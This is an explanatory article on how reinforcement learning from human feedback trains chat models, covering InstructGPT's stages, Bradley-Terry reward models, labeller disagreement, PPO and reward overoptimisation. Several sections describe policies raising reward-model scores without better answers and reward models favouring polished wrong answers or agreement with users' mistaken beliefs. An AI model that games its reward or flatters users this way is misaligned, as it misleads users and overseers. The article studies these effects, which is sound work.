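# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in chat models: how it works, what it costs to compute, and how it affects agreement with users

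## From pretrained model to chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result but cannot define one with a formula. Developers ask people to choose between outputs, train a separate network to predict those choices, and then adjust the system to produce outputs that the network scores highly. RLHF is one of the steps that turn a text-prediction program into an assistant that answers questions. It became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022.

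Lambert's book-length introduction, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes this step as needing far more resources than training on example answers alone. The step also rewards answers that people approve of, which are not always the right ones.

### What pretraining produces

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 774 million parameters. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

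Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, sets these numbers. The training program takes passages from a very large body of text, compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next, and shifts the parameters so that this token becomes slightly more probable. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

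p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

To generate text, software draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If the text starts with a user's prompt, this produces a plausible continuation of the prompt, which may not be an answer.

A pretrained model may continue a prompt instead of following it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3. Given an instruction in French to write a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more instructions to write stories. Given some computer code and a question about the purpose of one variable, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. The team picked these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and GPT-3 did answer the coding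 question about half the time. Both outputs resemble text on the web, where one writing exercise often follows another and options often follow a question. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that the model guesses at a pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page.

Larger models behave in the same way. Lambert prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model from Meta, with the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation began with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model of the same size with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The pretrained model could produce the correct name but had no tendency to treat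 the prompt as a question and stop after answering it.

### The stages of training, as InstructGPT used them

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that many later developers copied. Ouyang and colleagues built it from GPT-3 in sizes of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling firm, and chose them partly for their performance on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers trying earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. The contractors wrote the rest, because the first InstructGPT model needed plain instructions to learn from and GPT-3 users seldom sent them.

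| Stage | Training prompts | Written by contractors | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | a model answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| RL stage | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote the answers they thought the model should give, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations using next-token prediction, as in pretraining. The demonstrations were mostly short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts written by contractors and 88 for prompts written by customers. A model trained this way already answers a prompt instead of continuing its text.

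Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point to two weaknesses in training a model only to imitate demonstrations. Next-token prediction does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from harmless ones, such as a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to imitate every demonstration, including the poor ones. A comparison between finished answers provides information that a demonstration lacks, because it identifies a worse answer as well as a better one.

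In the next stage of training InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, most of them from the supervised models. Four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, so the 33,207 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. The instructions told contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when ranking. OpenAI reversed this priority for the final evaluation of the models.

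OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings. This network starts as a copy of a supervised model with its last layer removed, and it outputs a single score for each prompt and answer. Training raises the score of the answer people preferred relative to the lower-ranked one.

The reward model saves human labour. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, explains that the reward has to reflect human preferences, but asking a person every time would cost too much. Each reinforcement learning run in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments used 2 million generated answers, compared with 5,000 human judgements for style tasks and 60,000 for summaries. That is 400 answers per judgement for style tasks and about 33 for summaries.

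The chat model itself does not change again until the RL stage, where it is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy generates an answer to one of the 31,144 unlabelled prompts, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the supervised model it started from. Even so, the early runs made the model worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI partly reversed the decline by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

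Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them. OpenAI did this only to a small extent for InstructGPT.

### What the training achieved

Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. Some of that margin arose because GPT-3 tends to continue a prompt instead of answering it. When OpenAI put worked examples before each GPT-3 prompt to show the kind of answer wanted, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 71 ± 4% of the time. In the result that drew most attention, labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

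Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 measures the combined effect of supervised fine-tuning and the later stages of RLHF. InstructGPT's win rate of 73.4 ± 2% against the 175-billion-parameter supervised model better isolates the effect of the later stages. Learning from comparisons did improve the model, but by less than the GPT-3 result suggests.

All these percentages measure approval by paid judges, which is also what the training maximised. Ziegler and colleagues had already warned that it is risky to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its training signal. Even if the model satisfies the judges, such a test cannot show that they reward the right things. OpenAI partly addressed this objection by hiring further labellers who had produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the original 40 labellers.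 However, the new labellers came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these preferences belong to a narrow group of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote and judged responses to prompts that OpenAI's customers sent.

InstructGPT also made things up less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, such as summaries. It still handled questions with a false premise poorly. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before adding that no hard evidence supported them. GPT-3 also accepted the premise, so the example does not show that RLHF created the problem. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set held too few prompts of this kind.

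### Where the method came from

The method was first used outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which looked better. With 700 of these judgements, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the task's true reward. The researchers also used 900 judgements to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips in less than an hour, although it was unclear how to write a reward for backflips by hand. When they collected judgements only at the start of training, the learned reward could be incomplete. In the table-tennis game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

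Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models two years later. It worked well for style, and people preferred the trained model's vivid or cheerful continuations to the original model's by a wide margin. It worked less well for summaries, because the models became what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their labellers more closely and collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model beat the human-written summary 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Part of the advantage came from the trained models' longer summaries, but their larger model still won about 65% of the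 time after a correction for length. InstructGPT applied the same procedure to the full range of customers' requests.

### Human, AI and verifiable rewards

People have always used the term "RLHF" loosely. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, it covered everything done to a model after pretraining. Used this broadly, the term groups together methods that get their reward from different sources, and the source affects both how much compute training takes and what behavior it encourages.

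In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human labeller. The chat model writes two candidate answers, an AI judge picks one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model or to adjust the chat model directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing the probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ with the probability that the AI judge does. The results depend on how close the two probabilities are, because the chat model can inherit any bias in the judge. The review cites evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue at much lower cost. In the best-known version, Anthropic's constitutional AI, the judge works from principles written in ordinary language, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement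 Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes. People still write the principles but don't have to judge each pair of answers.

A verifiable reward comes from a program rather than from human preferences. The program runs the model's code against a set of tests or compares its final number with a known answer. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives the usual definition, a reward of 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, whereas a reward model typically returns a score on a continuous scale. A model that agrees with a user's wrong sum gets a reward of 0 from such a check, although a human judge might reward it. Most requests to a chat assistant, such as those for advice or a letter of condolence, can't be checked this way.

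The choice of reward also matters to the debate over what training after pretraining can do. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, describes RLHF as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. Lambert accepts much of this picture but rejects the stronger claim that the later stages teach only style. He points out that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can lead a pretrained model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is a good objection to the stronger claim, but it depends on verifiable rewards, so it does little to challenge OpenAI's description of training on human preferences.

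Developers now combine these methods. Lambert divides current practice into supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, includes the third. Even the preference stage may involve little new human judgement. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on an open training recipe, describes a stage labelled RLHF for which the developers collected no new comparisons. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between chat answers, but ignored the choices. The policy wrote new answers, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model, scored them. The developers then subtracted from each score a penalty that grows with the length of the answer.

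A model trained this way receives human feedback indirectly, through the judgements used to train the borrowed reward model. The recipe was designed to avoid new annotation, so it is weak evidence of how companies that can pay for their own annotation train their models. Lambert puts budgets for such data at $100,000 to $1 million, which is more than open projects can usually afford. The *Rufus-Air* developers still had to choose which HH-RLHF prompts to keep, because training on the unfiltered set made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

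## The reward model learned from human comparisons

During the RL stage, nobody reads the chat model's answers, so a quality that people value affects training at this stage only if it affects the reward model's score.

### Why people compare answers

Word counts and spelling mistakes are easy to put in a formula but have little to do with whether an answer helps anyone, so the reward model learns from people's judgments. People can score each answer, say from 1 to 7, or compare answers with each other. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In simulated robot tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores even when a program supplied accurate labels, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely. In Atari games, where the team had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label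 was consistently better.

Marks and comparisons can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both from people for 500 pairs of answers and found that they conflicted for 58% of the pairs, including those where the marks were equal but people clearly preferred one answer. The conflicting pairs tended to be close in quality. In one example, annotators gave the denser answer a higher mark but chose the more accurate one when they saw both side by side.

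InstructGPT's contractors rated each answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked the answers, but OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book, describes training on rankings as common practice.

### From choices to scores

Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two are related. Most reward models use one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, each answer has a hidden score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

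P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how likely the higher-rated player is to win.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the labeller did choose A, the loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is

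loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) = −log 0.69 = 0.37

with natural logarithms. If the labeller chose B, the loss is −log 0.31 = 1.17. Other differences give these values:

| Preferred score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Strength of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
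| −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is the slope of the loss, which sets how strongly a training step pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The push is almost zero when the model already scores the preferred answer much higher, and strong when it scores the rejected answer much higher. It is just as strong when the model is right and the labeller chose the wrong answer. Christiano and colleagues allowed for labellers' mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which keeps the predicted probability below 0.95 however large the difference in scores becomes.

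*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether A wins.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 still give a predicted probability of 0.69. The added constant can vary from prompt to prompt, since labellers only compare answers to the same prompt. A score of 1.2 therefore does not show that an answer is good, or that a poem scoring 1.2 is better than a tax explanation scoring 0.4. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. The size of a difference does matter, since doubling both scores in the example raises the difference to 1.6 and the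 predicted probability to 0.83.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

A reward model's last layer outputs a single number, rather than the score for every token in the vocabulary that a language model's last layer outputs. Developers usually read this number at the final token of the answer, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The network processes text from left to right, so the number can reflect the whole prompt and answer only at the end.

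OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT models of every size. A 175-billion-parameter model might have predicted human choices better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have required much more compute in the RL stage.

A ranking of nine answers produces 36 pairs, and each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all the rankings into one dataset, a single pass could update the reward model on the same answer eight times. The model overfitted after one pass, fitting the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

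The team solved this by processing all the answers to a prompt together. The network scores each of the nine answers once, and the software then computes the 36 pairwise differences in score and averages their losses. Scoring both answers for every pair would take 72 passes through the network instead of nine. Grouping the answers also made the reward model much more accurate on new comparisons. The 36 pairs still provide far less information than 36 independent judgements, because they come from one person reading one set of answers.

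### How noisy the comparisons are

InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons, whereas random choices would match about half the time. The additional labellers OpenAI hired for evaluation agreed more often, at 77.3 ± 1.3%, although they had taken no screening test. Expertise does not obviously increase agreement, since the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed with one another 73 ± 4% of the time.

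To see how well a reward model predicts the choices of people outside its training data, OpenAI split its labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the models mostly learned preferences the labellers shared.

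A reward model can in principle predict a labeller's choice more often than two labellers agree. If 84% of labellers prefer the same answer in each pair, two random labellers agree 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of the time, but a model that always predicts the popular answer is right 84% of the time. If labellers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, an agreement rate of 73% limits the model to 73% accuracy. By this estimate, InstructGPT's reward models were between 3 and 14 points short of the best possible accuracy. Narrowing that range would require several labels per pair, but OpenAI mostly collected one to save money.

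Later reward models are not obviously better at predicting individual choices. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, on MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 answer pairs, each judged by four people. The models matched individual choices 65% and 64% of the time. The prompts and people differ from OpenAI's, so these figures are not evidence of a decline.

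Many recent benchmarks avoid this noise by testing for correctness instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the paper's results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 out of 100. It scored 98.4 at picking the answer that stayed on topic, 84.6 on factual accuracy, 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions such as answering without the letter u. The related model that the *Rufus-Air* developers used averaged 78.4. Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original RewardBench, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

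The 84.1 cannot be compared directly with InstructGPT's 70%. RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model finds the correct answer, while OpenAI measured whether it predicted a person's choice, and people often disagree about answers that are equally correct. A high score also does not guarantee a good chat model. Malik and colleagues found that results could get significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families.

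### What the score measures

A reward model's score predicts how much a particular group of people, following particular instructions, would approve of an answer. The prediction applies to prompts and answers like those the group saw. Of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered OpenAI's survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

Instructions to labellers can affect the model in unintended ways. OpenAI told its labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. When a user asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's weight, and then said the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to give hedged answers higher scores.

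The difference between approval and quality is clearest when a fluent answer is wrong and a blunt one is right. Suppose a user in London asks why July is warmer than January. One answer claims, in three polished paragraphs, that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July. The other reads: "Axial tilt. The Earth is farthest from the Sun in July." If 60% of labellers miss the error and choose the polished answer, the scores that best fit their choices put the wrong answer ahead by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. These scores accurately predict what labellers choose, which is what the reward model is trained to do. More labels from the same people would make the estimate more precise but would not reverse it.

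*Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that labellers may reward confidence in a wrong answer, or prefer a longer answer because it looks more helpful. Still, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's ratings of an answer's correctness agreed almost perfectly with their ratings of its overall quality, which suggests that labellers do care about the truth. But they can only reward what they believe is correct. OpenAI generally told its labellers to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked. That helps with a question about contract law, but people who believe the distance theory have no reason to skip the question about July.

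The factual part of RewardBench 2 gives some idea of how often reward models fail in this way. The best model overall chose an inaccurate answer about 15% of the time. That figure depends on two language models' judgments of which answers were accurate, and people checked only a sample.

The choice of answers to compare also limits what a reward model can learn. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a preference for a certain format but not for subtle truthfulness. A labeller who shares a user's mistaken belief may also prefer the answer that agrees with it.

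### Labellers who want different things

A common objection to reward models is that a single score cannot represent people who disagree. Averaging would remove the disagreement if it came only from carelessness, but Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly has other causes. Labellers had conflicting preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and on 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2, a similar collection from Nvidia. More than 75% of these conflicts involved matters such as length, level of detail or an ambiguous prompt. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, labellers disagreed over whether a 356-word answer was better than a 53-word one.

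Reward models tend to treat pairs on which labellers disagree as if they had a clear winner. Researchers tested whether a small score difference could identify these pairs, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance. On the MultiPref dataset, a Bradley-Terry model scored 0.46 when trained on majority votes and 0.44 when trained on every individual label. Even a perfectly fitted model would lose information, because equal scores can mean either that all the labellers are indifferent or that half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other.

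Some patterns of disagreement do not fit any set of scores. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. No three scores can reproduce that cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model scores all three answers the same and predicts a 50% win rate in each pair, where the true rate is 67%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles also occur when different qualities decide different comparisons. It cites a proof that researchers cannot identify the kinds of labeller in a pool from pairwise choices alone and need rankings of at least three answers. OpenAI had such rankings for InstructGPT but split them into pairs for training.

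Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise a related problem that arises even with a single labeller, which is that comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large because people choose them equally often. They prove that no algorithm using only such choices can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

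One paper proposes asking labellers how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five people. The labellers reported that this took 6–10% longer per item. Training on these amounts reduced the error in predicting new amounts by 56% compared with training on choices alone. Some advantage was to be expected because the test used the same kind of label as the training. The payments were also hypothetical.

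*From Approximation to Emergence* defends the single score by treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are literally a single number. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help a user whose preferences differ from the majority's. Another reply is to clean the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes removing pairs on which annotators disagreed too much, and the resulting reward model led the original RewardBench in October 2024. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. Removing disputed pairs improves the data when the disagreement is noise, but when it reflects belief, the reward model is left with no evidence about the questions that divide people.

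Zhang and colleagues instead trained the reward model to predict both an average score for each answer and a variance, which is larger when people are likely to disagree about the answer. This model predicted choices on MultiPref as accurately as the ordinary model (66%) and raised the measure for finding contested pairs from 0.46 to 0.62, which is better than chance but still unreliable. Developers must also still decide what the chat model should do with a contested prompt. Ouyang and colleagues accept that no system can suit everyone at once and suggest training models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. Someone would still have to choose the groups, and the answers given to one group can affect people outside it.

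## How reinforcement learning updates the chat model

The RL stage uses the reward model's scores to change the chat model. The training objective combines the score with a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage, because the reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those the labellers compared.

### The reward and the penalty

The RL stage searches for the policy π that maximises

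J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E stands for an average over prompts and over the policy's answers, so the first term is the average score of the policy's own output. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from before the RL stage. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it:

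KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio (the difference in brackets) is a sum over tokens. It is zero when both models give the answer the same probability. It can be negative for a single answer, but its average over the policy's own answers is never negative. The weight β sets how much each unit of divergence reduces the reward.

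Suppose an answer scores 1.5, the log-ratios of its tokens sum to 6, and β is 0.05. The penalty is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3, which leaves a reward of 1.2. A sum of 6 means the policy is e⁶ ≈ 400 times as likely to write this answer as the reference model is. If the answer has 100 tokens, the policy reaches that ratio when each token is, on average, about 6% more likely than under the reference model.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the penalty, the best policy would give only the highest-scoring answer, since any probability on other answers lowers the average score. This would be true even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. They cite earlier work, on tasks from translation to code generation, in which maximising reward alone made text less fluent and less varied.

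OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues also tried other values, and people rated the model highest with β at around 0.01 to 0.02 and poorly with β at 0 or 2.

### One iteration of PPO

During the RL stage, InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 answers, or rollouts, over 500 iterations of 512 answers each. There were about 31,000 prompts, so the policy answered each one roughly eight times.

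The training program starts each iteration by drawing prompts at random. The current policy writes an answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores it. The reference model then computes the probability it would have given each token in the answer, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward token by token.

A single score for a whole answer does not show which tokens helped. PPO estimates this with the critic, a network that predicts at every token how much reward is still to come. InstructGPT's critic had 6 billion parameters and started as a copy of the reward model. The program compares its predictions before and after each token:

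δ_t = r_t + V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

V(s_t) is the critic's prediction from the text before token t, V(s_t+1) is its prediction after the token is added, and r_t is any reward given at the token itself. For most tokens, r_t is just the negative of the KL penalty. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 before a token and 1.1 after it, and the penalty is 0.02. Then δ = −0.02 + 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.38, so the token was better than predicted. At the last token, there is nothing left to predict, so the reward model's score takes the place of V(s_t+1).

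The benefit of some tokens appears only several words later. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, therefore adds the δs of later tokens to each token's δ, usually with weights that shrink with distance. The sum is the token's advantage, an estimate of how much better the answer turned out than the critic predicted at that point.

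The program next splits the batch into eight groups of 64 answers and updates the policy on each group in turn. It also trains the critic to predict the answers' rewards more accurately. Then it discards the answers, and the updated policy writes 512 new ones.

### From advantages to new parameters

The policy's update follows a formula called the policy gradient:

g = E_t[∇ log π(a_t | s_t) · A_t]

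Here a_t is the token that the policy chose, A_t is its advantage, and ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction to shift the model's parameters to make that token more probable. The program multiplies this direction by the advantage and averages the results over all tokens in the batch. This makes tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable, and advantages further from zero produce larger changes. The calculation uses the score only as a number, so either a reward model or a unit test can supply it.

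The formula assumes that the answers come from the policy as it is now, which is strictly true only for the first update after they were written. Schulman and colleagues report that repeated updates on the same answers often changed the policy so much that they ruined it. PPO makes some reuse possible by tracking the ratio ρ_t between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it. The program then maximises

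L = E_t[min(ρ_t · A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_t)]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. OpenAI used ε = 0.2 for InstructGPT, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.20 when the policy generated it, and updates raised this to 0.26. The ratio is 1.3. If the advantage is 2, the unclipped term is 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 and the clipped term is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The formula takes the smaller value, 2.4, which stays the same if the probability rises more. The token therefore stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.24.

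If the advantage is −2 instead, the two terms are −2.6 and −2.4, and the smaller is −2.6. This term changes with the token's probability, so the gradient still lowers that probability again, as it should for a poor token that has become more probable.

Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside the range, according to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026). It does not set a hard limit, because all tokens share the same parameters and updates for other tokens can still raise a probability past 0.24.

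Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best version with a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39. That last average was negative because of one task, in which a robot called HalfCheetah runs. The policies were also tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the results are weak evidence about language models. Clipping probably had less effect in InstructGPT's training, since OpenAI went over each batch only once.

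Clipping limits how fast the policy changes by comparing it with the version that generated the current batch. InstructGPT's KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model instead, which limits how far it moves over the whole stage.

### The ideal solution

The objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

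where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. For a single prompt, the objective can be rewritten as

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. The reference model supplies the initial probabilities, and the reward serves as the evidence.

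The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's score. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero, so training reweights answers that the model could already give.

The strength of this reweighting depends heavily on β. In the earlier example about why July is warmer than January, the polished but wrong answer scored 0.41 above the correct one. Suppose the reference model gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and the correct one 90%.

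| β | Increase in the odds of the wrong answer | Its probability under the ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 14% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 times | 46% |
| 0.05 | about 3,300 times | 99.7% |
| 0.02 | about 640 million times | over 99.99% |

With β at 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, which matches the labellers' odds of 60 to 40. With the small values developers use, the ideal policy almost always chooses the response that a modest majority prefers.

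Real training may stop well short of this. A run has a limited number of updates, and Korbak and colleagues note that no setting of the network's parameters may reproduce π* exactly. A language model also assigns some probability to almost any text, so which answers it "could already give" is a matter of degree. An answer with a probability of one in a million is unlikely to appear among eight rollouts, and the program can only reward answers that the policy writes. Updates on similar prompts can still make such an answer more probable indirectly.

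### Reward overoptimisation

If the reward model makes mistakes, a policy can raise its score without improving its answers. When further training makes the answers worse, researchers call it overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgements at every point of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true, or "gold", reward.

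This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, of which the team held back 10% for testing. They used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each one, mostly with no KL penalty. The gold score rose at first, then peaked and fell, while the learned score kept rising. The following curve fitted the gold score well:

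R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so a smaller b lets the policy move further before its answers get worse. Larger reward models had a smaller b and almost the same a. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave an improvement that four passes over the same comparisons did not.

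The team found a similar rise and fall with best-of-n sampling, a simpler method in which a fixed model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. They give an example based on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a reward model with 12 million parameters:

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
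| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | a tornado full of sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The learned score rises in every row, but the tornado is a much worse answer than the sponge. Scores for single questions do not follow the average curve closely, and here the gold score recovers at the end. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer.

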